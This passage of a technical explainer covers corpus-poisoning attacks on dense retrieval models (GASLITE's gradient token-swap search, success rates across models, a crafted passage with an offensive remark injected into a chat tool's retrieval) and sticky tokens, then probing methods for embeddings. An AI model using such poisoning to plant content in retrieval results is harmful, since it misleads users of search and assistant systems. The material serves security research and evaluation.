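The program improves its string by swapping one token for another. A typical vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so each position has about 30,000 possible swaps, and running the model on all of them would take too long. HotFlip, a 2018 method that most of these attacks build on, estimates the effect of every swap from a single backward pass through the network.

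Let $e_t$ be the starting vector that the model looks up for the current token $t$. The backward pass gives the gradient $g$, which lists how fast the similarity changes as each number in $e_t$ increases. Replacing $t$ with another token $t'$ then changes the similarity by approximately

$$(e_{t'} - e_t)\cdot g.$$

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, with $e_t = (0.1, 0.4)$ and $g = (0.3, -0.2)$. A token at $(0.6, 0.1)$ has an estimated gain of $0.15 + 0.06 = 0.21$, and a token at $(0.2, 0.9)$ has an estimated loss of 0.07. These are first-order estimates, which extend the slope at the current token in a straight line. The line can be inaccurate for tokens whose vectors are far away, so the program uses the estimates only to make a shortlist. It then runs the model on each shortlisted swap and keeps the best.

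GASLITE repeats this for 100 rounds. In each round, it averages the gradient over 50 copies of the string, each with one random token changed, which makes the estimate less dependent on the current string. It then picks 20 positions at random and goes through them in turn, checking the 128 most promising tokens for each one (about 256,000 exact checks per passage in all). It also discards any swap that would produce different tokens when converted to text and back, because an attacker submits text, which the model may split into different tokens from the ones the program chose.

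Ben-Tov and Sharif removed these features one at a time in a test with a single passage about Harry Potter. The full method got the passage into the top ten for 85 percent of the queries it had trained on. This fell to 74 percent without the check on written text and to 71 percent without the averaged gradient.

### Nine retrieval models under attack

Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked nine open models on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with real search queries. In the easiest setting, the attacker knows the exact query and adds one passage targeting it. For each of the 50 queries tested, GASLITE's passage ranked first in all nine models.

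One query asks for the name of the horse of Hopalong Cassidy, a fictional cowboy. The passage built for the model E5 opens with an offensive remark about disabled people and continues with near-gibberish such as "hopalo has cree - nancy animal name cassidyging is 1771 his racehorse". Its cosine similarity to the query was 0.976, compared with 0.905 for the best genuine passage, which gives the horse's name in its first sentence.

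In a harder setting, the attacker knows only the subject of the queries. The researchers chose eight concepts, including Harry Potter, vaccines and mortgages. They gave the program half of the MS MARCO queries about each concept and tested the resulting passages on the other half. The table gives the share of these held-out queries for which at least one added passage reached the top ten, averaged over the concepts. For models that use cosine similarity, it also gives the average cosine between a query and an unrelated offensive statement, as a rough indication of crowding.

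| Model | Score | Cosine of query and unrelated statement | One passage added | Ten passages added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | dot product | – | 99.9% | 100% |
| Contriever-MS | dot product | – | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| ANCE | dot product | – | 29.2% | 61.0% |
| multi-qa-mpnet-base | dot product | – | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| Arctic | cosine | 0.17 | 51.4% | 79.0% |
| E5-base | cosine | 0.69 | 42.6% | 70.4% |
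| GTR-T5 | cosine | 0.40 | 17.0% | 45.0% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | cosine | 0.02 | 12.4% | 37.9% |
| all-mpnet-base | cosine | 0.00 | 5.0% | 26.5% |

Ten passages make up about one millionth of the collection, yet they reached the top ten for most held-out queries in six of the nine models. Some held-out queries resemble ones the program had seen, which helps the attack a little. On the 30 percent least similar to any known query, the success rate was 57 percent for one concept, compared with 64 percent on all held-out queries, and 59 percent for another, compared with 72 percent.

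When the attacker targeted queries on every subject at once, even 100 passages reached the top ten for fewer than 20 percent of queries in seven of the models. The exceptions were Contriever, at 94 percent, and Contriever-MS, at 54 percent.

A model's score on such a test depends partly on the search method. With one passage per concept, the older attack by Zhong and colleagues placed passages in GTR-T5's top ten results for only 0.2 percent of held-out queries. GASLITE raised the figure to 17 percent, so a tester who had used only the older attack would have mistakenly considered the model safe.

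To estimate how much room for improvement remained, Ben-Tov and Sharif left out the text and put the mean vectors themselves into the index, as if the search had hit its target exactly. GASLITE's passages achieved most of the success of these ideal vectors in every model. The differences between models therefore come mainly from how their embeddings are arranged and scored, and much less from how hard it is to find a suitable text. (The mean vector is the best answer to the averaged objective, though not necessarily the best for reaching the top ten, so a cleverer attack could do better still.)

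The nine models are small and several years old, but newer ones did not resist the attack much better. The researchers repeated the tests on three more recent models, including the smallest Qwen3 embedding model. GASLITE again reached the top ten for every individual query, and when the attack targeted concepts, the Qwen3 model was about as vulnerable as the average of the original nine.

### Dot products and vector length

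To help explain why some models are easier to attack, Ben-Tov and Sharif looked for properties that the more vulnerable models share. One is scoring by dot product. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so no text can score higher with a query than the query does with itself. Under the dot product, a longer vector can raise a text's score, even above the query's score with itself. In Contriever-MS, the query about the cowboy's horse scored 2.36 with itself and 1.97 with the best genuine passage, while the crafted passage scored 4.29.

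Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas measured these lengths in an attack that used no queries and aimed at the mean of the stored passages. Against Contriever, the crafted passages' embeddings had an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal ones. At five times the normal length, a passage with a cosine of 0.2 to the query scores as high as a normal passage that points in the query's direction. With crafted passages equal to 0.01 percent of the collection, the attack reached the top 20 for over 80 percent of queries on two datasets. Dragon+, which also uses dot products, was much more robust, and the embeddings of passages crafted against it were hardly longer than normal ones (70.87 against 65.65).

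Length therefore seems to matter more than the choice of dot product as such. The table supports this, since apart from the two closely related Contriever models, the dot-product models are less vulnerable than Arctic and E5, which use cosine. However, two of the nine models started from the same network, MPNet, and attacks with ten passages succeeded about twice as often on the one that uses dot products as on the one that uses cosine. Those two also pool token vectors differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the score.

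Training data might also explain Contriever's results, since it is the only one of the nine models that was not trained on MS MARCO. But Contriever-MS was trained on it and did no better against attacks on a concept. These are all correlations across a few models that differ in many ways, and Ben-Tov and Sharif leave the question of cause to future work. A direct test would train the same network twice, once with each score, and attack both versions.

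### Does crowding make a model easier to attack?

Among models that use cosine, only direction can help the attacker. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that the attack tended to succeed more often in models with higher anisotropy, and they suggest that a narrow cone of queries takes fewer passages to cover. There is a simple geometric reason to expect this. Suppose that $n$ query embeddings $u_1, \dots, u_n$ each have length one, and that the average cosine over all pairs of different queries is $r$. Let $S$ be their sum. Multiplying out its squared length gives $n$ products of a vector with itself, each equal to 1, and $n(n-1)$ products of different vectors, which average $r$:

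$$\|S\|^2 = n + n(n-1)r.$$

The normalised mean is $m = S/\|S\|$, and its average cosine to the queries is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \cdot m = \frac{S \cdot S}{n\|S\|} = \frac{\|S\|}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}}.$$

The average cosine between the queries and any unit vector $v$ is $S \cdot v / n$, which is largest when $v$ points along $S$. For large $n$, this maximum approaches $\sqrt{r}$. If the queries have an average cosine of 0.7 with each other, one well-placed passage can have an average cosine of about 0.84 to them. If they average 0.1 with each other, the highest possible average for a passage is about 0.32.

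This difference is not decisive, because crowding raises the scores of competing passages too. In E5, the unrelated statements had an average cosine of 0.69 to the queries but never reached the top ten for any of them. For a query about introducing a new baby to the family, the two best genuine passages scored 0.859 and 0.854, so a crafted passage at 0.84 would have ranked below both.

A simplified case shows how much of the advantage remains. Suppose that crowding comes from one direction shared by all texts and raises a cosine of $s$ to $\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}s$. The average cosine between queries then rises from 0.1 to 0.7, and the best crafted passage rises from 0.32 to 0.84. A genuine passage with a cosine of 0.6 rises to 0.87 and still ranks above the crafted one, but a genuine passage with a cosine of 0.4 rises only to 0.80 and now ranks below it.

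| | Without crowding | With crowding |
|---|---|---|
| Best crafted passage (average) | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Strong genuine passage | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Weaker genuine passage | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The crafted passage gains more than the genuine ones because averaging the queries cancels much of what distinguishes them and keeps the direction they share. It can now beat any genuine passage whose original cosine was below about 0.51, up from 0.32. Crowding helps the attacker here, but by much less than you might expect from seeing the cosine rise from 0.32 to 0.84. In real models the outcome also depends on how many strong competitors each query has, which the average cosine does not measure.

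The measurements are also mixed. Among four of the five cosine models in the table, those that give unrelated texts lower similarity are less vulnerable. The fifth, Arctic, was the easiest to attack even though its unrelated statements scored only 0.17. Its queries may be close to one another and far from most passages, which the similarity column would not show. *MemPoison* (2026), which studies attacks against the stored memories of AI agents, also reports that more anisotropic models tend to be easier to attack. But *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026), which compares five text encoders under coordinated poisoning, reports that less anisotropy favours the attacker. According to *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), researchers have hardly explored the link between geometry and robustness in newer retrievers built from large language models.

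A related idea is the hub, an item that appears among the top results for many different queries. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) says that hubs arise naturally in spaces with many dimensions and that they appear for 20 to 50 percent of queries or more, compared with an expected 2 to 5 percent for normal documents. GASLITE in effect builds a hub for a chosen set of queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that training a model to spread its embeddings out might deter such attacks. But *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* cites evidence that spreading embeddings out more does not necessarily improve clustering and may conflict with it.

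### Single tokens that pull scores toward a fixed value

GASLITE's strings work as a whole and against chosen queries, but a search can also find single tokens that disturb comparisons between almost any two sentences. Participants in a 2024 competition on the data-science site Kaggle noticed one in Sentence-T5, an embedding model from Google. Adding several copies of the Romanian word "lucrarea" to a sentence made its embedding more similar to those of unrelated sentences. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Sticking to the Mean* that the word pulls the similarity toward about 0.8, even lowering it if it was already higher, while a word like "and" has much less effect. They call tokens like "lucrarea" sticky.

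Their definition uses the average cosine $u$ between the embeddings of different tokens in the vocabulary, with each token embedded as a text of its own. A token $t$ is sticky if, for all sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ and every way of inserting $n$ copies of $t$ into $s_2$,

$$\left|\cos\big(E(s_1), E(s_2 + n \text{ copies of } t)\big) - u\right| \le \epsilon.$$

The copies may go at the beginning, at the end or in random places. Chen and colleagues insert eight copies and set the tolerance $\epsilon$ separately for each model, from 0.03 to 0.21.

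Nobody can check all sentences, so their detector works in four steps:

1. It keeps only sentence pairs with a similarity below $u$, where a pull toward $u$ is easiest to see.
2. It removes tokens that cannot occur in normal text, such as fragments of characters.
3. It inserts each remaining token into five sampled pairs, scores how much and how often the similarity rises, and keeps the top 2 percent of tokens.
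4. It tests these candidates on all the remaining pairs and accepts those that stay within $\epsilon$ of $u$ every time.

The first step makes the search practical, but it limits the detector to confirming the upward pull. The definition also requires a downward pull, which the researchers observed in examples but did not test for every token.

The detector found 868 sticky tokens in 40 models, counting a token once for each model in which it is sticky. Each model had between 2 and 103, and the number did not follow the size of the model or its vocabulary. About 7 percent were special tokens, such as the marker for the end of a text, and 22 percent contained characters outside the English alphabet. But some were ordinary English words, such as "carpet", "heating" and "human" in E5-base and "village" in GritLM-7B.

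To measure the practical effect, Chen and colleagues added sticky tokens to the texts of standard test datasets until they made up 10 percent of each text's original length. As a control, they did the same with random tokens from the vocabulary. These are some of the retrieval scores, out of 100, on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and abstracts:

| Model | Nothing added | Random tokens | Sticky tokens |
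|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-base | 45.8 | 44.6 | 26.8 |
| Instructor-base | 57.9 | 57.7 | 43.5 |
| GTE-Qwen2-7B | 79.6 | 79.7 | 72.6 |
| E5-base | 71.9 | 71.4 | 71.0 |
| BGE-base | 73.8 | 72.9 | 73.7 |

On a medical collection, sticky tokens lowered Sentence-T5-base's score from 28.6 to 13.7, while random tokens lowered it by only 0.2 points. In six of the eleven models tested on SciFact, however, the drop from sticky tokens was less than three points larger than the drop from random ones, and in two of those six it was smaller. A token can therefore meet the definition of sticky in a test with eight copies and still have little effect on a search system.

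The researchers looked for a mechanism inside Sentence-T5-base. They added sticky or random tokens to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences and measured how strongly the other tokens attended to the added one, that is, how much of its vector they mixed into their own. Sticky tokens received very high attention weights, above 0.4, more often than random tokens did. The difference grew in the later layers and was largest near the end. If many token vectors take much of their content from the same added token, their average will be nearly the same whatever the sentence is about. That fits the observed pull, but the evidence comes from one model, and the researchers did not test whether reducing the attention removes the pull.

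Chen and colleagues also conjecture that anisotropy makes sticky tokens possible. If a token moves every sentence to roughly the same point, and all other sentences lie in a narrow cone, that point's similarity to each of them will be about the same. But a point at nearly right angles to most sentences would also give a constant similarity, close to zero, without any cone. Anisotropy may therefore explain why the similarity is high in many models, but not why it is constant.

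Their results are inconclusive. The detector found 24 sticky tokens in all-mpnet-base and 21 in E5-base, although the average cosine similarity between tokens was 0.19 in the first and 0.74 in the second. These counts are hard to compare because the tolerance differs between models. The average over tokens is also an unreliable substitute for the average over texts, though the researchers assume otherwise. In BGE-large, the token average was 0.57, but Parupudi measured only 0.31 for random text pairs.

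### Nonsense strings and ordinary inputs

The main objection to using a search as an explanation is that it finds strings like "hopalo has cree", which nobody at the law firm will write in a lease. The models saw few such strings in training, if any, so their scores for them may be more or less arbitrary and may reveal little about how they compare two normal leases. Some of the evidence supports this objection. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas tested passages built for one model on six others, and most of the success rates were 0.0 percent. If the strings exploited a general weakness in how embedding models handle meaning, more of them should have worked on the other models.

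Within one model, though, the passages can still be retrieved when they are joined to other text. Ben-Tov and Sharif took the ten passages they had built from MS MARCO queries about Harry Potter and inserted them into the text of the first novel. They then loaded all seven novels into Open WebUI, a chat program that retrieves passages for a language model. The program cut the text into new pieces, often joining a crafted passage to part of the story. The researchers asked 20 new questions, and for 65 percent of them, at least one of the three retrieved passages contained the attacker's statement, compared with 5 percent when they had inserted the statement alone.

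For security, it does not matter that the strings are unnatural, because an attacker chooses the input and can repeatedly cause a failure that would almost never occur by chance. It matters more when the aim is to understand ordinary errors, and the best response then is to look for the same failure in readable text. GASLITE includes such a case, a baseline that appends the query to the offensive statement without any search. The resulting passage contains no answer, but it reached the top ten for 31 to 96 percent of queries, depending on the model, and the top rank for 6 to 84 percent. A passage that repeats a question can thus outrank passages that answer it, which could easily happen with ordinary documents, such as a list of frequently asked questions without the answers.

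*One Word is Enough* (Karmakar, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with an even smaller edit, inserting into a document a single word close in meaning to the query as a whole. Choosing the word's position by gradient raised the document's rank in up to 91 percent of cases, by 13 places on average. Placing the word at the very beginning raised the rank in 57 percent of cases on the same model and queries. This is weaker evidence for embedding models, because the study tested re-rankers, which read the query and document together instead of comparing two separate vectors. A rise in rank is also not always an error, since adding a relevant word may make the document slightly more relevant.

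A search can also stay closer to normal language. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, start from a real document and change its token vectors directly. One part of their objective keeps the vectors close to the originals, and another rewards changes to the tokens. A second network, trained for this purpose, turns the changed vectors back into text. This text has lower perplexity than the text produced by token swapping, which means that a language model gives its tokens higher probability on average, but it is still nonsense to a human reader.

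The objection therefore limits what a tester can conclude from a search, but the search is still useful. A string it finds proves that the model can fail in a certain way, but doesn't show how often the model does so on the documents people actually write, and the reason for the failure may be peculiar to that string. The tester can learn more by turning the string into a hypothesis about readable text, for example that repeating the query raises the score more than answering it, and measuring that on matched pairs. None of this shows how much a vector still records about its text when the score is wrong. The embedding of a GASLITE passage points toward questions about Harry Potter, but the attacker's statement may still be recoverable from it, and finding out requires a method that reads the vector itself.

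## Training probes to find what an embedding encodes

A probe is a classifier trained on embeddings to test one guess about what they encode. If it can separate lease clauses that require notice from clauses that waive it, using only their embeddings, the embeddings must contain something that differs between the two groups. That difference could be the notice requirement, but it could also be vocabulary, length or subject. Fitting the classifier is quick, and most of the work goes into ruling out these other explanations.

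### Fitting and testing a probe

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect texts and label each one, for example with 1 if a clause requires notice and 0 if it waives it.
2. Embed the texts with the model frozen, which means that its weights stay as they are.
3. Fit a linear classifier on part of the embeddings.
4. Measure its accuracy on the rest, which should cover other topics and use other sentence templates.

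The usual classifier is logistic regression. It learns a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$, and gives an embedding $x$ the probability

$$p(\text{label} = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}.$$

The probe classifies an embedding $x$ as having the property when $w \cdot x + b$ is positive, so $w$ is the probe's direction for the property. A mass-mean probe is even simpler, because its direction is just the average embedding of the examples with the property minus the average of those without it.

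A probe's accuracy on its training texts is weak evidence of what an embedding encodes. With 768 numbers per embedding, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of up to 769 texts, including a random one. A related problem affects a result in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara, 2026). The paper looks for a linear map that sends related word pairs, such as a noun and its plural, to zero and keeps unrelated pairs away from zero. It reports zero error for inflected and derived words in all three models, but it computes that error on the pairs used to fit the map. Each of these relations had about 100 to 200 pairs, fewer than the vectors have dimensions. For one-to-one relations of that size, a perfect map exists for almost any set of vectors, even random ones.

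A random split into training and test texts can also miss errors. Suppose most waivers in the law firm's sample come from office leases and most notice clauses come from leases on flats. The probe could learn to tell offices from flats and still do well on the test texts. Keeping whole topics out of the training set and testing on them exposes this error. Doing the same with templates shows whether the probe relies on fixed wording.

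In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) fitted mass-mean probes to the internal vectors of 25 language models to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They then tested whether a probe fitted on one kind of error, such as a misplaced "ever", could detect another, such as a verb that disagrees with its subject. They also fitted probes on shuffled labels and counted a success only if the real probe did at least five points better. When they probed the token just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical, where a probe should find nothing, the real probe's advantage stayed below two points. At the end of the sentence, the probes transferred across a broad range of English errors and to some extent across languages.

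### Ten probing tasks from 2018

Much of this practice goes back to *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018), which extended earlier probing work to ten tasks with 100,000 training sentences each. In some tasks, the probe predicts a surface property, such as sentence length. In others, it predicts the tense of the main verb or whether two adjacent words have been swapped. In the tense task, no main-verb form occurs in both the training and the test sentences, so the probe cannot succeed by memorising that "lied" is past tense.

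The researchers compared trained networks with several simpler sources of information. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Input to the classifier | Tense | Number of the subject | Two words swapped | Two clauses swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Weighted word counts | 77.7 | 68.9 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| Average of fastText word vectors | 89.1 | 82.1 | 50.8 | 54.8 |
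| Recurrent network, untrained | 89.2 | 85.8 | 70.6 | 68.3 |
| Same network, trained to translate into German | 90.5 | 90.9 | 72.1 | 76.2 |

An average of word vectors, which ignores word order, comes within two points of the translation network's 90.5 percent, so that score alone is not strong evidence that learning to translate taught the network about tense. The average does well because verbs in a sentence tend to share a tense. In 95.2 percent of the test sentences, the main verb has the same tense as most of the sentence's verbs, so a probe can do well without finding the main verb.

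Averaging cannot reveal swapped words, so it scores at chance on that task. The untrained network scores 70.6 percent because, even with random weights, it processes the words in order. Translation training adds only 1.5 points to that score, but it adds about eight points on swapped clauses, which is better evidence that training contributed something.

### Random labels as a control

A powerful enough probe can also learn the task on its own, using the vectors only to identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a score called selectivity. They probed an older language model, ELMo, for the part of speech of each word. They then created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in all sentences. These labels contain no grammatical information, so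 a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network gains a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 21 points on the random one. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about the vectors, which is a good reason to start with a linear probe. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes individual words easier to identify.

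For sentence embeddings, a tester could give each key word or topic a random label in the same way. This control is informative only when the test texts reuse key words or topics from the training texts, because a probe cannot predict a random label for a new one. Using different key words in the training and test texts, as Conneau and colleagues did for tense, directly prevents the same kind of memorisation.

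*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as trivial and unlike real language, because their best solution is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.5 percent on random labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. It ranked worst on selectivity among the probes compared, although the paper's other test had suggested it was the best. Each random label depends only on the word, so a vector that records which word it represents contains enough information to find the label. This contradicts the control's assumption that vectors cannot encode random labels. High accuracy on the control may therefore reflect informative vectors rather than an overly powerful probe.

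### How many bits the labels cost

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure of how easily a probe learns. Imagine that Alice has the embeddings and their labels, Bob has only the embeddings, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block without any help from a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain after every block. Let the blocks be $B_1, \dots, B_m$, with $n_1$ labels in the first. Let $q_j(k)$ be the probability that the probe trained on all blocks before $B_j$ gives to the correct label of text $k$. The total number of bits is then

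$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{m} \sum_{k \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j(k)}.$$

With two possible labels, encoding the first 100 labels takes 100 bits. If the probe then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the next 100 take about 15 bits, compared with about 74 at a probability of 0.6. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well therefore produces a long code, even if its final accuracy is high.

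Voita and Titov tried this on Hewitt and Liang's two tasks with a large probe. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5 percent for real parts of speech and 91.9 percent for random ones, but the real labels took 96,000 bits to encode and the random ones took 515,000. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3 percent against 93.7), but they still took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones. The code lengths also changed little across ten probe designs, whereas selectivity depends heavily on the design.

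### Averaged word vectors as a baseline

To test whether a model did anything beyond looking up its words, one can fit the same probe to an average of static word vectors, which are the same for each word in every context. Random labels and code length cannot show this. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) applied this baseline to well-known claims about large language models. The original studies had decoded the location of places, the dates of historical figures, pain and emotions from the models' internal vectors, and some presented this as evidence that the models represent the world.

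| Property | Measure | Averaged static vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude of a place | $R^2$ | 0.50–0.59 | 0.87 |
| Year of a person's death | $R^2$ | 0.42–0.57 | 0.78 |
| Painful situations against controls | AUROC | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |

(An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The first two rows use Llama-2-7B and the last uses 25 models.) For emotions, Barenholtz used stories written by a language model that was told never to name the emotion. Averaged static vectors still identified the right one of twelve emotions 41 to 51 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for guessing. The instructions banned words like "grief" but still allowed the vocabulary that usually surrounds them.

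The language models do better in every row, but a high score mostly means that the probe found the right country, since a predictor given only a place's country reaches an $R^2$ of at least 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe, one of the static models. When Barenholtz held out one continent at a time, the probes on every representation did worse than guessing that continent's average, although they had worked well on a random split.

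Some of the remaining gap comes from ambiguous names. Static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which separate places and people with the same name, scored 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, compared with about 0.89 and 0.82 for Llama-2 on the same items. Barenholtz concludes that decoding alone cannot show that language models have a model of the world, but does not claim that they lack one. The same reasoning applies to embedding models. If a probe finds "requires notice" as well in averaged word vectors as in the model's embeddings, the model need not have combined the words in any way for the probe to succeed.

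### Subjects, objects and implied meaning

Linear probes can recover who does what to whom from some sentence embeddings, although word counts don't contain this information. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, built 29,645 sentences on the pattern "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. Because "the chef will see the actor" contains the same words, a probe on word counts could name the right subject only about half the time. Linear probes on EmbeddingGemma's embeddings identified the subject in 99.8 percent of new sentences, the verb in all of them and the object in 99.9 percent. On an embedding model built from ModernBERT, the figures were 99.3, 100 and 96.5 percent.

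Zhang and McCoy explain the result with a simple formula. They represent each sentence as a sum of terms, each combining a word's vector with a vector for its role, and then apply a linear map to the sum. The formula accounts for at least 90 percent of the variance in the embeddings. They could also calculate probe weights from the fitted formula, without training a probe, and for EmbeddingGemma these weights worked about as well as trained ones.

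However, all the sentences share one template, and the training sentences contain every occupation in both roles. The probe may have learned to read the second word rather than the grammatical subject. Testing it on "the chef will be seen by the actor" would show which it learned. Even if the probe finds the subject, the similarity score may give the subject little weight. In *ALEE*, EmbeddingGemma ranked the correct sentence above one with swapped roles only 76.5 percent of the time, though on more varied sentences.

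Results are weaker for meaning that a text implies without stating it. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested embeddings on seven datasets of this kind. One tests implicature, as when "Bart managed to pass the test" suggests that nobody expected him to. Others cover a speaker's stance toward a politician, prejudice that a text only hints at, and the political leaning of news articles. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

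| Representation | Implicature | Stance | Social bias | Political leaning | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 48.5 | 51.3 | 59.2 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| Word counts (bag of tokens) | 56.5 | 73.4 | 80.7 | 41.6 | 62.2 |
| BGE-large | 68.3 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 51.5 | 68.0 |
| E5-Mistral | 78.1 | 81.1 | 84.8 | 71.5 | 74.9 |
| OpenAI-large | 76.0 | 83.7 | 85.4 | 66.3 | 75.0 |

Sun and colleagues describe the gains over word counts as marginal. That fits the smaller models, whose average gains were 3 to 8 points, but models built from large language models averaged gains of 11 to 13 points, and E5-Mistral gained 30 points on political leaning. Every model improved only slightly on social bias, perhaps because the words alone already reveal most of it. The averages also combine results from trained classifiers with results from tests that pick the label whose embedding is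 most similar to the text's, so a low score does not always mean that the information is missing. All the models compared are older than EmbeddingGemma and the Qwen3 embedding models.

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, are more pessimistic about the method itself. They used BERT's input vectors for the names of everyday things to predict the properties that people list for those things. On one dataset of 541 concepts, the predictions scored 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 that compares the ten top-ranked properties with the true ones. Predicting the property lists from themselves scored only 0.27, so the method was close to its ceiling. When the researchers assigned the properties to concepts at random, the score was still 0.10, presumably because of regularities such as some properties being much more common than others.

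They conclude that the scores come from the structure of the datasets and not from meaning, and they describe the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the real ones. But the real score of 0.25 is two and a half times the shuffled score of 0.10, which supports a milder conclusion. In another test, they replaced each concept's true category with a random one, and the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of whether the vectors encode categories. Categories may be a small share of the listed properties, in which case even a complete failure on them would barely lower the total. A separate probe for categories would be a better test.

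### A perfect probe and a cosine of 0.995

Even a probe that passes all these controls shows only that a property is encoded, not that it is used. Take two embeddings of length one that agree in everything except their last coordinate,

$$a = \left(\sqrt{0.9975}\,u,\; 0.05\right), \qquad b = \left(\sqrt{0.9975}\,u,\; -0.05\right),$$

where $u$ is a unit vector that holds the rest of the content. If the last coordinate is always positive for clauses that require notice and negative for clauses that waive it, a probe that reads its sign is right every time. Yet the cosine similarity is

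$$a \cdot b = 0.9975 - 0.0025 = 0.995.$$

A value of 0.05 is not unusually small for a unit vector of 768 numbers, which would each be about 0.036 if they were all the same size. The probe succeeds because, unlike cosine similarity, it has adjustable weights and can make the last coordinate's weight as large as necessary. Only noise in that coordinate could cause errors.

The same arithmetic shows how much the property can affect a search. If the content of a query and a document has a cosine of $\rho$, their full similarity is $0.9975\rho + 0.0025$ when they agree on notice and $0.9975\rho - 0.0025$ when they disagree. Agreement therefore raises the similarity by 0.005 compared with disagreement, regardless of $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.8$, the scores are 0.8005 and 0.7955. This difference usually has little effect on the ranking, but it can swap two documents with close scores. For the query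 about introducing a new baby to the family, the scores of E5's two best genuine passages differed by only 0.005.

### Information that training never needed

An embedding may contain information that is hardly used because training did not remove it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A comparison version had the same number of examples, but tense varied. A probe then identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8 percent accuracy for the encoder trained only on past tense and 82.9 percent for the encoder trained on varied tense.

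Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. When the researchers used random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent for the same type of encoder, still above the 50 percent expected from guessing. In an experiment with artificial data, encoders also retained information that was irrelevant to the task. Today's embedding models usually start as general language models, so their embeddings probably also keep properties that contrastive training never rewarded.

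### Removing the probe's direction

To find out whether a property affects the scores, one can delete it from the embeddings and see what changes. If $w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, then

$$x' = x - (x \cdot w)\,w, \qquad x'' = \frac{x'}{\|x'\|}.$$

The first step projects the embedding onto the space at right angles to $w$, so a probe along $w$ gives the same output for every embedding. The second step rescales the result to length one. In the example above, removal makes $a$ and $b$ identical, and 0.8005 and 0.7955 both become 0.8. The method needs only stored vectors, so API access to the model is enough.

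The tester then measures how far the cosines move, how many of each query's top ten results change, and how often the model still ranks minimal pairs for that property correctly. If the law firm removes the direction for notice and the results for "termination without notice" stay the same, its search tool was making little use of what the probe had found.

Removing any direction changes the scores a little, so the tester should repeat the procedure with many random directions. In $d$ dimensions, removing one typically changes a cosine of $c$ by about $(1 - c^2)/d$, which is 0.0005 for $c = 0.8$ and $d = 768$. The change from 0.7955 to 0.8 is nine times as large. In crowded models, a few directions dominate and a random direction will usually overlap little with them, so a fairer comparison removes random directions with the same total variance as what was removed in the test. Barenholtz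 did this when deleting the part of a language model's vectors that static vectors could predict.

The random comparison does not rule out effects from correlated features. If clauses that waive notice are also more informal, the probe's direction may partly encode formality, and removing that direction could change the scores because it removes information about formality. The minimal pairs help because both texts in a pair can have the same level of formality.

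### Amnesic probing

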